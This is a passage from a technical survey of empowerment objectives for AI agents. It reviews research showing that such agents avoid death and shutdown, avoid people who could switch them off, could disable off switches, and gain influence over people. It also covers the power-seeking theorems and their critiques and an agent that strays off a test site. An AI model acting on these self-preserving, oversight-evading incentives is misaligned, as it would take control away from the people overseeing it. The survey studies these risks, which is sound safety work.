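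Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine also proved a result in favour of these methods. The theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the reward after the skills have been learned, and that the agent then adapts by a particular procedure. Under these assumptions, the learned mixture of skills is the starting point that minimises the agent's worst-case regret, where regret is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done.

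The lamp example shows why a mixture can be a good starting point. A robot that picks A or B at random lights the red lamp 45% of the time, the green lamp 45% and the blue lamp 10%. A and B each have a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.9 bits from this average, while C's is only 0.06 bits. More generally, when a channel is at capacity, no available behaviour is farther from the average than the behaviours in use. If the difficulty of adapting grows with this divergence, starting from the average keeps the greatest possible difficulty as low as it can be. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so a designer who knows roughly which tasks will come up may be able to choose a better starting point.

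Mutual information does not depend on which label goes with which skill. Suppose an agent has learned to go north with skill 1, south with skill 2, east with skill 3 and west with skill 4. If it shuffles the numbers and the decoder shuffles its answers to match, the probabilities in the reward formula stay the same, and so do the rewards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this relabelling a symmetry when the agent assigns the labels to itself. It is harmless in skill discovery, because the agent can try each skill and see where it leads. It would matter if the labels were a person's goals, because an assistant could then earn full reward for reliably taking someone east whenever they wanted to go north.

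## Does an agent that maximises its own empowerment seek control?

An agent that maximises its own empowerment seeks control because it is rewarded only for influence over what it senses. How this affects people is harder to predict, since it depends on what the agent can sense, how far ahead it looks and what it expects people to do.

### Balancing, building and staying alive

The standard demonstration uses a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth until it has enough energy to reach the top. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023), a controller that maximised empowerment did this without any reward for being upright. It pushed at the motor's limit for 10 to 13 seconds, depending on the version of empowerment, and then kept the pendulum balanced with very small torques. *Unsupervised Real-Time Control through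 Variational Empowerment* (2017) explains that the agent swings the pendulum up because it has the most influence over the state when the pendulum is upright.

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone used empowerment to swing a double pendulum into a handstand and to keep a simulated bicycle from falling. A bicycle that leans more than 12 degrees counts as fallen, and no action has any effect after that, so its empowerment is zero. The controller kept the bicycle upright for the full 20 seconds from a wide range of starting conditions. Salge and colleagues note that the states people usually choose as goals in such problems have high empowerment. That is partly because of the problems chosen. Keeping a bicycle upright is nearly the same as keeping control of it, but empowerment would work against a controller whose task was to bring a pendulum to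 rest at the bottom.

Other experiments let the agent rebuild its surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani placed agents with different bodies in a small world of earth blocks, which the agents could pick up, place or destroy. Each agent looked 15 steps ahead and counted only its own position as an outcome. An agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases. An agent that could fly destroyed blocks, because they only got in its way. An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it could not have climbed out of any hole it dug. Being able to dig still added to its empowerment, although it never dug.

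The researchers also calculated how much empowerment each rebuilt world would give the other bodies. As the climbing agent worked, its changes sometimes happened to suit a flying agent, but they usually left the other bodies worse off. A second climber could have used the staircase immediately. The objective did not include these benefits or harms to others.

In another of their worlds, lava spread across the ground and killed any agent next to it. The agents built islands, sealed themselves in caves or dammed the flow, and none died in about 50 trials. The designers set no penalty for dying. The agents avoided death because a dead agent cannot affect anything and so has zero empowerment. The same reasoning applies to anything else that would stop the agent from acting, including a person who can switch it off.

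### A person who can switch the robot off

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot that shares a room with a person and has a safety mechanism that shuts it down whenever the person is within a fixed distance. They mapped the robot's empowerment at every position, using 2,000 random paths that the person might take over the next three steps. Empowerment was zero within the shutdown distance and low just outside it, because the person might step closer.

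A simple calculation gives a sense of the incentive. Suppose a robot can move to any of four cells, and that a person stops it with probability $q$ before it moves. When the person stops it, its sensors read "off" whatever it was trying to do. The capacity of this channel is

$$C = (1-q)\log_2 4 = 2(1-q) \text{ bits}.$$

If the person is as likely as not to stop the robot, it has 1 bit of empowerment. Moving out of range or disabling the switch would give it another bit. The robot in Salge and Polani's simulation could only move, so the simulation mapped which positions it would prefer but did not test whether it would tamper with anything.

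Even a person who poses no threat can reduce the robot's empowerment. Someone who moves unpredictably adds noise to the results of the robot's actions, so a robot that maximises empowerment avoids unpredictable agents in general. When Salge and Polani gave the robot a more accurate model, in which the person was heading for the upper left, the zone of low empowerment moved and its edges sharpened. If the person was reliably predictable, the robot could keep more of its empowerment at close range by staying on the side the person was moving away from. A robot that is still learning also has reason to keep its distance, because its ignorance about people lowers its empowerment just as real randomness would. Salge and Polani suggest that such a robot would need something like the socialisation that animals and children go through.

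Christian Guckelsberger and colleagues ran an experiment with a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game, where the human player could kill the companion with one arrow. The companion's model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, so it always avoided the player's line of fire. The researchers then added a "trust" assumption, under which the player would never take an action that reduced the companion's empowerment to zero. With this assumption, the companion was less inclined to flee.

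The trust assumption changes the agent's forecast but not its objective. In the four-cell example, it amounts to setting $q$ to zero, which removes the reason to avoid the person. That works for a game companion whose player doesn't want to shoot it. It is a weaker safeguard for a robot with an off switch, because people install off switches in order to use them. If the robot updated its model after a few shutdowns, it would again have an incentive to avoid the person.

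### Control of a shared variable

In these maps, the robot's empowerment drops in the same area where the person's actions have the most effect on the robot's position. Salge and Polani argue from this that control of a shared variable is, in general, a limited resource, so if one agent has full control of it, the other has none.

Information theory supports a version of this claim. Let $X$ be the shared variable, and suppose that a person and a robot choose their actions $A^H$ and $A^R$ independently. Then

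$$I(A^H; X) + I(A^R; X) \le H(X).$$

A lamp that is either on or off has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the robot and the person have at most 1 bit of influence over it to divide. Suppose the lamp lights a staircase, with the robot's switch at one end and the person's at the other, and flipping either one changes the lamp's state. The person has the full bit if the robot leaves its switch alone, but none if the robot flips its switch at random, because the lamp then ends up on half the time whatever the person does.

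The inequality limits the combined influence that the two parties exert at the same time. Their capacities can add up to more than this limit, because each capacity is calculated from what the other party is expected to do. Both have a capacity of 1 bit if each expects the other to leave their switch alone. A robot that maximises its own empowerment therefore benefits when the person leaves the second switch alone, or uses it so predictably that the robot can allow for it. By taking that switch away, the robot could guarantee that the person doesn't interfere.

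The limit applies to one variable at a time. A robot that builds a staircase or unlocks a door creates new outcomes that the person may also be able to use, so one party's gain is not always the other's loss. The conflict is greatest over things that only one of them can decide, such as whether the robot stays switched on.

### Influence as an end and as a means

Many arguments about AI and power concern agents that have some other goal and acquire influence because it helps. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

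$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from state $s$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The formula for empowerment, $\max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n} \mid s)$, involves no rewards.

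Suppose an agent can move in one step to any of $k$ places and stay there, and the reward at each place is an independent, uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the place with the highest reward, and that reward averages $k/(k+1)$.

| Places available | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.91 |

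Empowerment and POWER both rise with the number of options, but POWER levels off. Going from five options to ten adds one bit of empowerment but only 0.08 to POWER, because an agent with five options can usually find a good one already.

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER partly because empowerment needs an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment depends on whether the horizon is odd or even, however long the horizon is. In another, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon, although only one of them lets the agent choose an earlier and a later outcome independently. They acknowledge that a version of empowerment that counts whole trajectories might fix this. POWER also depends on an arbitrary choice, the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. If $\mathcal{D}$ puts all its weight on a reward for being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest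 possible POWER.

Their theorems deal with this by comparing each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. Suppose an agent must choose between a left-hand room with one place to stay and a right-hand room with two, and the three places have different rewards. If the best place is on the left, swapping its reward with one on the right makes going right optimal. Going right is optimal in four of the six ways to assign the rewards. In general, if the options after one action contain a relabelled copy of the options after another, the first action is optimal for at least as many permutations as the second. A related result, for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for most permutations if shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave.

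The proofs assume a finite world that the agent observes fully, a policy that is exactly optimal, and options that match under relabelling. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, and they had no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from other agents. The optimal action also does not always lead to the state with more POWER. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the second action is optimal for two thirds of randomly drawn rewards. An agent with a particular goal may do better by pursuing it directly than by making a detour to keep more options open.

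An agent that seeks power as a means to a reward will give up some of that power to get the reward. In the five-cell corridor, an agent with a reward waiting in cell 1 walks there and stays, even though it can reach fewer cells from the end. An agent that maximises empowerment at a two-step horizon stays at the centre, for the same reason that the block-world agent kept its option to dig but never used it. The two kinds of agent also differ over shutdown. Turner and colleagues need a counting argument to show that most rewards favour avoiding shutdown, and a designer could still choose a reward that doesn't. An empowerment reward favours avoiding it without that argument, because being shut down within the horizon scores zero.

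### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the mathematics but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe by seeking power needs agents that pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A proof that power is useful for many goals does not show that agents would go that far. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

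He also objects to counting permutations, because designers choose rewards with care and we can infer little about their choice from the number of bad rewards available. He points out that most permutations of the true moral values would rank harming an old lady above helping her, but this is no reason to expect a reasonably moral agent to harm her. The theorems also model an agent clever enough to overpower humanity as a simple reward maximiser that cannot weigh reasons against doing so.

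In his most pointed example, Dreamland, designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most rewards favour entering it. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would regard all these states as much the same. But then it matters little that shutdown was only one state, which undermines the original argument. Alternatively, the defender could accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy way to make them harmless.

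These objections do not refute the theorems or the modest claim that many goals give an agent some reason to keep its options open. Thorstad concludes that the argument from power-seeking needs other support, not that AI systems will be safe.

The objection about designers has less force against an agent that maximises its own empowerment, because its designer deliberately chose influence as the reward. As Thorstad says, it is still an open question how much influence such an agent would pursue and whether it would do so at people's expense. If the agent's sensors registered which sheep it was counting, a large enough Dreamland would offer it more bits than the outside world, much as the corridor agent scored highest in every cell when it had a record of its own actions. The agent would therefore enter Dreamland, but it would still have a reason to stop anyone from switching Dreamland off.

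### Power from curiosity

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that agents can also seek power for reasons other than external reward. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter that considers every computable hypothesis about its world and plans to maximise reward. A variant called Self-AIXI learns by predicting its own actions. They claim that as Self-AIXI improves, it also maximises empowerment, so it would gather control out of curiosity even when this brings no immediate gain in reward.

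Their derivation rests on an equation of the form

$$\text{variational empowerment} = I - \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_i \,\|\, \zeta_i),$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, $\pi^*_i$ is the optimal policy at step $i$, $\zeta_i$ is the agent's prediction of its own action, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. As the agent learns, the divergence shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. But this only closes the gap between the estimate and the true value, as happens when a decoder improves while the agent's behaviour stays the same. It gives the agent no reason to move to states where $I$ is higher, which is what seeking power would require.

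The link to curiosity is also weak, since empowerment rewards can discourage exploration. Hayashi and Takahashi illustrate their claim with an agent that prefers whichever of two regions offers more control when both give equal short-term reward. Any agent that already has an empowerment bonus would have this preference. The paper is purely theoretical and assumes unlimited computation and an agent whose hypotheses include the true world.

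### Estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured the influence of language model agents that browse websites or use software tools to complete tasks. Nobody had trained these agents to maximise their influence. The method, EELMA, takes text records of what an agent saw, what it did and what it saw later, and converts them into lists of numbers. It then trains networks to recognise the later observation, with and without the action as input. The difference between the two scores estimates effective empowerment. EELMA does not use the agent's goals or rewards.

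Song and colleagues first checked the estimates in a text-based grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlations between the estimates and the true values were between 0.80 and 0.94 (1 would mean an identical ordering). Agents that could not reason step by step before acting had much less influence. In the grid world, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

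They then tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. On three of the four sites, effective empowerment and average reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, possibly because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. When all four sites were pooled, the correlation was only 0.39, but no simpler measure of how varied an agent's behaviour was exceeded 0.16.

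Three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model were tested on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, the empowerment estimates rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and the rewards rose in the same order. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, smaller models had higher estimates. The smaller models invented invalid commands, and the resulting variety of error messages counted as influence.

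Effective empowerment can indicate competence when agents are good enough at their tasks to differ, but it is weak evidence about their motives. All these agents were following instructions, and an agent that cares only about its assigned task will score highly if its actions reliably have different effects. Song and colleagues write that high empowerment need not mean that an agent is power-seeking.

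Two of their observations that might suggest agents seek control have other possible explanations. On the Reddit tasks, a Qwen model left the test site in about 40% of its attempts, often for the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. The researchers call this jailbreaking, but they also attribute it to the model often confusing the copy with the original. In another test, agents had to find a password on a hidden page and log in as an administrator. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) A monitor could use such a jump to detect when an agent gains new access, but these agents needed to log in to do their work. Evidence of a motive to seek control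 would have to come from cases where an agent acquires access that its task doesn't require.

### Short horizons, mixed rewards and indifference

The agents in these experiments look only a few steps ahead. This may ease some worries about control, but it does not prevent the agents from making large changes to their surroundings. A robot with a three-step horizon does not account for someone who might switch it off in an hour, and agents in the block world largely ignored the lava until it began to cut off places they could reach. Yet with a 15-step horizon, the same agents fetched a block, carried it to a stream of lava and built a bridge, even though they chose each action only for the empowerment of the next state. Researchers use short horizons mainly because longer ones take more computation, not as a safeguard. Salge and Polani want longer horizons so that robots can take account of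 long-term harm to people.

Designers can also combine empowerment with a task reward. Salge and Polani describe a physical robot that followed a person according to a fixed rule while trying to preserve its own empowerment. It kept clear of walls and avoided a narrow passage between itself and the person. Here empowerment acts only as a preference among ways of doing a job, but its influence depends on its weight. If the total reward is the task reward plus $\lambda$ times empowerment, the agent will sacrifice as much as $\lambda$ units of task reward to keep one bit of empowerment. With a small $\lambda$, the agent will rarely resist an off switch when obeying it loses little empowerment and disobeying loses a lot of task reward. However, the task reward may itself favour staying switched on, and lowering $\lambda$ does not remove that incentive.

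Salge and Polani reply that empowerment does not inherently draw an agent towards people or drive it away from them. A robot that needs people to repair or recharge it would stay close to them if its model covers a long enough period to include the benefit. A robot that people might obstruct would avoid them. The agent therefore has no hostile motive, but nothing in its objective restrains it when a person is in the way. Where people make no difference to its empowerment, the agent is likely to drift away from them over time, which is why Salge and Polani add transfer empowerment from the person to the robot.

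## Can an information objective keep an agent responsive to a person?

An information objective can reward an agent for reacting reliably to what a person does. However, it rewards obedience no more than any other equally reliable reaction, and some versions reward the agent for influencing the person instead.

### A stand-in for Asimov's laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani looked for a general guideline to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws. Asimov's robots must keep people from harm, follow orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. To follow such rules, a robot would have to understand words like "harm", whose scope even people dispute in court. Salge and Polani therefore replaced each law with a channel capacity.

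| Law | Replacement | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| First: protect people | Human empowerment | Person's actions to person's sensors |
| Second: obey | Transfer empowerment | Person's actions to robot's sensors |
| Third: self-preservation | Own empowerment | Robot's actions to robot's sensors |

The robot tries to keep all three high while it does its main job. Salge and Polani do not present this as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

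One simulation shows how human empowerment could protect someone. A laser bars a person's way, but the robot is immune to it and can block the beam with its body. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so the robot has a reason to go there, whether or not the person wants to pass. This incentive appears only when the person is close enough to get past the beam within the horizon. The person's empowerment falls when the robot stands right beside them, because the robot gets in their way.

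Combining the three quantities is harder. A robot that put human empowerment strictly first would never act on the other two, because almost every action changes human empowerment slightly. A weighted sum avoids this, but Salge and Polani had no principled way to choose the weights. They conjecture that maximizing human empowerment alone, over a long enough horizon, would also produce the behavior the other two are meant to encourage.

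### Transfer empowerment from person to robot

Let $A^H$ be a sequence of $n$ actions by the person, and let $S^R_{t+n}$ be the reading of the robot's sensors afterwards. The transfer empowerment from person to robot is

$$\mathfrak{E}^{H \to R}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^H)} I(A^H; S^R_{t+n} \mid s).$$

Transfer empowerment is a capacity, so the robot scores well if the person could affect what it senses, whether or not they do. The robot and the person also need different sensors, because transfer empowerment would equal human empowerment if both could sense the whole world. In the simulations, each therefore senses only its own position.

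A person can affect the robot's sensors directly, for example by pushing the robot or closing a door in front of it. The person can also affect them through the robot's own reactions. If the robot sees the person step left and steps left too, its position sensor carries information about what the person did.

Salge and Polani mapped a case of direct influence in the room with the safety shutdown. When the robot is near the shutdown distance, the person can stop it by stepping towards it or keep it running by stepping away. Transfer empowerment is therefore slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance. The robot's own empowerment falls there, so maximizing transfer empowerment draws the robot towards the ring, while maximizing its own empowerment drives it away.

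In a second simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight. Transfer empowerment is then fairly high wherever the robot can see the person without being shut down, and it peaks some distance from the person. Salge and Polani use the term "operational proximity" for this kind of closeness, in which the person can affect the robot even from across the room. Because the copying rule was programmed in, the simulation shows why such a robot would stay in view, but not that a robot would learn to copy. To reward a robot for learning to copy, a designer would have to optimise the robot's own policy as part of the objective, which Salge and Polani suggest as an extension.

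Transfer empowerment from robot to person would also keep the two together. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction partly because a robot can make its own reactions more reliable, whereas people shouldn't have to adapt theirs to suit a robot. They also want to avoid giving the robot an incentive to take control from the person.

### Reliability without obedience

Suppose a person signals left or right with equal probability. The robot then moves left or right, and its sensors register only where it ends up. The calculation is the same as for the two lamps with faulty wiring.

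| Robot's behaviour | Signals followed | Transfer empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the signal | 100% | 1 bit |
| Mirrors it with occasional errors | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Ignores it and moves at random | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always does the opposite | 0% | 1 bit |

The robot that makes occasional errors could gain 0.47 bits by becoming either perfectly obedient or perfectly disobedient. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person's goals.

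Salge and Polani recognise that the robot's actions need not match the person's in any particular way. They point out that people can learn how a robot reacts and use their own movements as "proto-gestures" to direct it. That would work for a toy car with reversed steering, but less well for a machine that speeds up the first time someone signals it to stop.

The score also depends on the robot's sensors. If the robot had a camera that recorded the person's signals, it would score the full bit by watching, without moving. A designer who wants the robot to respond has to leave the camera out of the calculation or measure the robot's actions instead.

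Capacity and effective information give different values for a stop signal. If someone says "stop" on only 1% of occasions, the signal carries at most 0.08 bits on average, so a reward based on actual behaviour gives the robot little reason to obey it. Capacity counts a reliable stop signal as one full bit, however rarely the person uses it. But capacity rewards the possibility of a stop more than the stop itself. If the person cannot restart the robot, transfer empowerment is zero once the robot has stopped, so a robot that chooses each next state by this score would have a reason to ignore the signal when it came.

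### Companions that influence the player

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, used the opposite direction of transfer. Their "NPCs", or non-player characters, are computer-controlled companions that should protect the player, support them and stay alive to keep helping. The companion chooses the action with the highest expected value of

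$$0.5\,\mathfrak{E}^{P} + 0.2\,\mathfrak{E}^{C} + 0.3\,\mathfrak{E}^{C \to P},$$

where the three terms are the player's empowerment, the companion's own empowerment, and transfer empowerment from companion to player. The researchers found the weights by experiment and used a horizon of two actions. They included the transfer term to keep the companion where it could affect the player and so be able to help.

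They tested the companion in the dungeon game mentioned earlier, where characters take turns to move, shoot or wait. In one scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player. The player's empowerment would fall to zero if they died, so the companion scores well by shooting the enemy or stepping into the line of fire. The companion scores less well when it faces the player, because it could then shoot the player too. In another scenario, which Salge and Polani describe, a companion driven only by its own empowerment did not follow the player into a narrow corridor. It followed once the researchers added the transfer term. They evaluated the companion qualitatively, by observing its behaviour in scenarios designed to test its duties.

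The transfer term can conflict with the player's interests. Although the player's own empowerment has the largest of these weights, an action that reduces it by one bit and increases the companion's influence over the player by two bits still raises the total by 0.1.

In *New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018), Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius used the same framework to design enemies that choose actions to raise their own empowerment and lower the player's. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) report in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that these enemies also maximised their influence over the player's next state, which mostly made them stay near the player. A reward for influencing someone can therefore keep an agent close to that person whether it is helping or attacking them.

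### Rewards for changing what others do

Jaques and colleagues rewarded artificial agents directly for affecting one another's actions. At each step, an agent $k$ considers what else it could have done and how another agent $j$ would have responded. Its influence reward is

$$c^k = \sum_{j \ne k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\big\|\,p(a^j \mid s^j)\big].$$

The first distribution is what $j$ does given $k$'s actual action, and the second is the average over $k$'s possible actions. Suppose that $j$ goes left half the time on average, but 90% of the time after the action $k$ just took. Then $k$'s reward is 0.53 bits. Averaged over $k$'s actions, the reward for influencing one other agent equals the mutual information between their actions. Each agent adds this influence reward, multiplied by a weight, to its reward from the game.

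Groups of five agents played two games in which greed hurts everyone. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents pick too many. The table gives the group's total reward at the end of training, with the best settings the researchers found for each method.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning, no influence reward | 89 | 485 |
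| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence estimated from a learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Each influence method outperformed standard learning in both games. In one Cleanup run, an influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so a neighbour could tell from its movements that there was an apple outside the neighbour's view. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or eat apples. Agents trained without the influence reward never opened the box, but those trained with it did so in 88% of attempts, since a free agent has more behaviour to influence.

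These results don't show that influence is generally helpful. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could influence others in uncooperative ways. Their games included a beam that took 1 point from the agent that fired it and 50 from its target, so an agent could change another's behaviour by harming it.

Jaques and colleagues argue that rewarding influence through messages is safer. The listener learns only from its game reward and can ignore any message, so it should respond only when doing so helps it. Consistent with this, the agents most influenced by messages also tended to get higher rewards, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that misled others would lose influence over time. Jaques and colleagues caution that this may not hold for one-off encounters. It also may not hold for people, who can act on a flattering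 or frightening message and not learn until much later whether it helped them.

### Learning an interface from a person's commands

In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) returned to the person's influence on the machine. They wanted to train an interface, such as one that converts hand gestures into robot movements, without knowing what the user is trying to do. Let $x_t$ be the user's command and $s_t$ the state when they give it. The obvious objective is $I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t)$, the information the command adds about the next state.

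But shuffling the keys on a keyboard leaves this score unchanged if people press the keys with the same probabilities, because each key still produces exactly one character. Reddy and colleagues assume that people give noisier commands when an interface is confusing, so they add a second term:

$$I(s_t; x_t) + I(x_t; s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = I\big(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})\big).$$

The added term equals $H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t)$. It is high when people use a variety of commands overall but are consistent in any given situation. Without the first part, $H(x_t)$, an interface could score well by frustrating people until they sent the same command every time.

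However, the penalty for noisy commands cancels when the two terms are added. Suppose a spacecraft drifts left or right equally often, and the pilot has one key to correct each drift. With a familiar layout, the pilot always presses the right key, so the first term is 1 bit and the second is 0. With a shuffled layout, the pilot presses the wrong key 20% of the time. The first term falls to 0.28 bits and the second rises to 0.72, so the total is still 1 bit. The total is higher for the familiar layout only if confusion also makes the commands less varied or harder to infer from their effects. Commands are harder to infer when several have the same effect, as may happen with a cursor stuck at the edge of the screen.

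The score was still useful in practice. Reddy and colleagues applied it to 540,000 time steps from earlier studies, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played a spacecraft-landing game. The average rank correlation between the score and users' success was 0.43. They then asked 12 people to steer a cursor through an interface that rotated their mouse movements by an unknown angle. The interface started with random angles and learned to maximise the score in under 30 minutes. Users reached their targets faster with the trained interface than with random ones, and the rank correlation was 0.87.

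The learned interfaces usually settled on either no rotation or a rotation of 180 degrees, so some of them did the opposite of what the mouse indicated. People could cope with this, and one participant described "just doing the opposite of what I normally did" and found a 90-degree rotation the hardest. Participants agreed more strongly that the system improved over time when they used the learned interfaces than when they used random ones (5.8 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale). They also felt more in control with the learned interfaces (4.9 against 4.1), but this difference was not statistically significant.

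In one set of landing-game data, the assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the pilot's commands, so it scored badly on the pilot's influence over the next state even though pilots did better with it. When Reddy and colleagues measured influence over the final state, up to 1,000 steps later, the score correlated positively with performance. The assistant had preserved the pilot's later influence by keeping the craft in the air. But with the longer horizon, an assistant can also score well while overriding someone now. The researchers say that choosing how far ahead to measure requires knowing when the user wants their commands to take effect.

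This objective uses the commands that people actually give, so an interface could raise its score by changing how people behave instead of serving them better. For instance, it could prompt them to issue more varied commands than their task requires. The interfaces that Reddy and colleagues trained had at most eight adjustable parameters, which left little room for such strategies, but a more capable assistant would have more room.

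### Being influenced and having influence

Abel and colleagues study an agent's susceptibility to influence in general, which they call plasticity. Over $n$ steps, an agent's plasticity in a particular environment is

$$\mathfrak{P} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(O_{1:i-1}; A_i \mid A_{1:i-1}).$$

Plasticity is the directed information from an agent's observations to its later actions. An agent that runs a fixed script has zero plasticity, however closely its sensors track the person. A robot with a camera would therefore gain no plasticity by watching someone's signals if it never acted on them.

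Plasticity mirrors empowerment because one party's observations can be another party's actions. If Alice and Bob interact only with each other, Alice's effective plasticity equals Bob's effective empowerment, and vice versa.

Abel and colleagues prove that an agent cannot have the maximum of both at once. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions and $|\mathcal{O}|$ the number of possible observations, then over the same $n$ steps

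$$\mathfrak{E} + \mathfrak{P} \le n \min\big(\log_2 |\mathcal{A}|,\ \log_2 |\mathcal{O}|\big).$$

The bound follows from the conservation law for directed information, because the total mutual information between actions and observations cannot exceed the entropy of either sequence.

Suppose a robot has two actions, a person has two signals, and they interact for ten steps. The sum of the robot's plasticity and its influence over the person's signals cannot exceed 10 bits. If the person signals at random and the robot always copies the latest signal, the robot's plasticity is 9 bits, since its first action comes before any signal. Its influence over the person's signals can then be at most 1 bit.

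If a designer requires a certain amount of plasticity to keep an agent steerable, the bound also limits the agent's empowerment over the same period. Abel and colleagues suggest balancing the two, because an agent with too little plasticity cannot adapt and one with too little empowerment cannot steer its environment. The limit need not make the agent weak, since more available actions and observations raise the bound, and many agents will operate well below it.

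The bound also doesn't guarantee that a person can interrupt the agent. It applies to influence in both directions over the same period, so an agent could take instructions in one period, then ignore everyone and act with full influence in the next. A designer who wants interruptions to work would have to require plasticity throughout the agent's operation.

The agent's plasticity has to be towards the right person. A robot in a kitchen also observes other people, the radio and the weather, and reacting to any of them counts as plasticity. If the person's behaviour is completely predictable, the agent's plasticity towards them is zero, even if it would stop the moment they asked. Abel and colleagues' full definition deals with this by taking the highest plasticity over a chosen set of environments. To test a stop button, that set should include an environment where someone presses it at unpredictable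 times. Even then, a robot that stops when the button is pressed would score the same as one that stops only when it isn't.

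## How can an assistant raise a person's empowerment without knowing their goal?

Responsiveness concerns a person's influence over the assistant. An assistant can also raise the person's influence over everything else by removing obstacles, even without knowing their goal. Researchers built three methods on this idea between 2020 and 2024. Each replaces channel capacity with something easier to estimate, and the substitutes can reward quite different behaviour.

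### Why not infer the goal?

An assistant is usually built to infer what a person wants from what they do, then help them get it. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, point out that this inference fails if people don't choose the way the assistant's model expects, or if their goal isn't among those it considers. In their example, a robot operates four doors, A to D, and a person is heading for C. The robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. Opening A or D wouldn't increase the person's empowerment, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

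Empowerment also suggests how much an assistant should do. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could carry the person past them or clear a path. Du and colleagues favour clearing the path, because the person then reaches the goal themselves.

Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, use the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues to justify protecting a person's options without knowing their goal. If most goals give an agent reason to keep its options open, then protecting someone's options should help with most of the goals they might have. Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that this holds only on average and is not guaranteed for any particular person.

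*AssistanceZero* (2025) defines an assistance game as one in which the person and the assistant work towards the same reward, but only the person knows it, so the assistant has to learn it. An assistant that maximises human empowerment does not have to learn this reward, but as a result it has no reason to favour the outcome the person wants over the others they could reach.

### Assistance via Empowerment

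Du and colleagues add human empowerment to whatever reward the assistant already has:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

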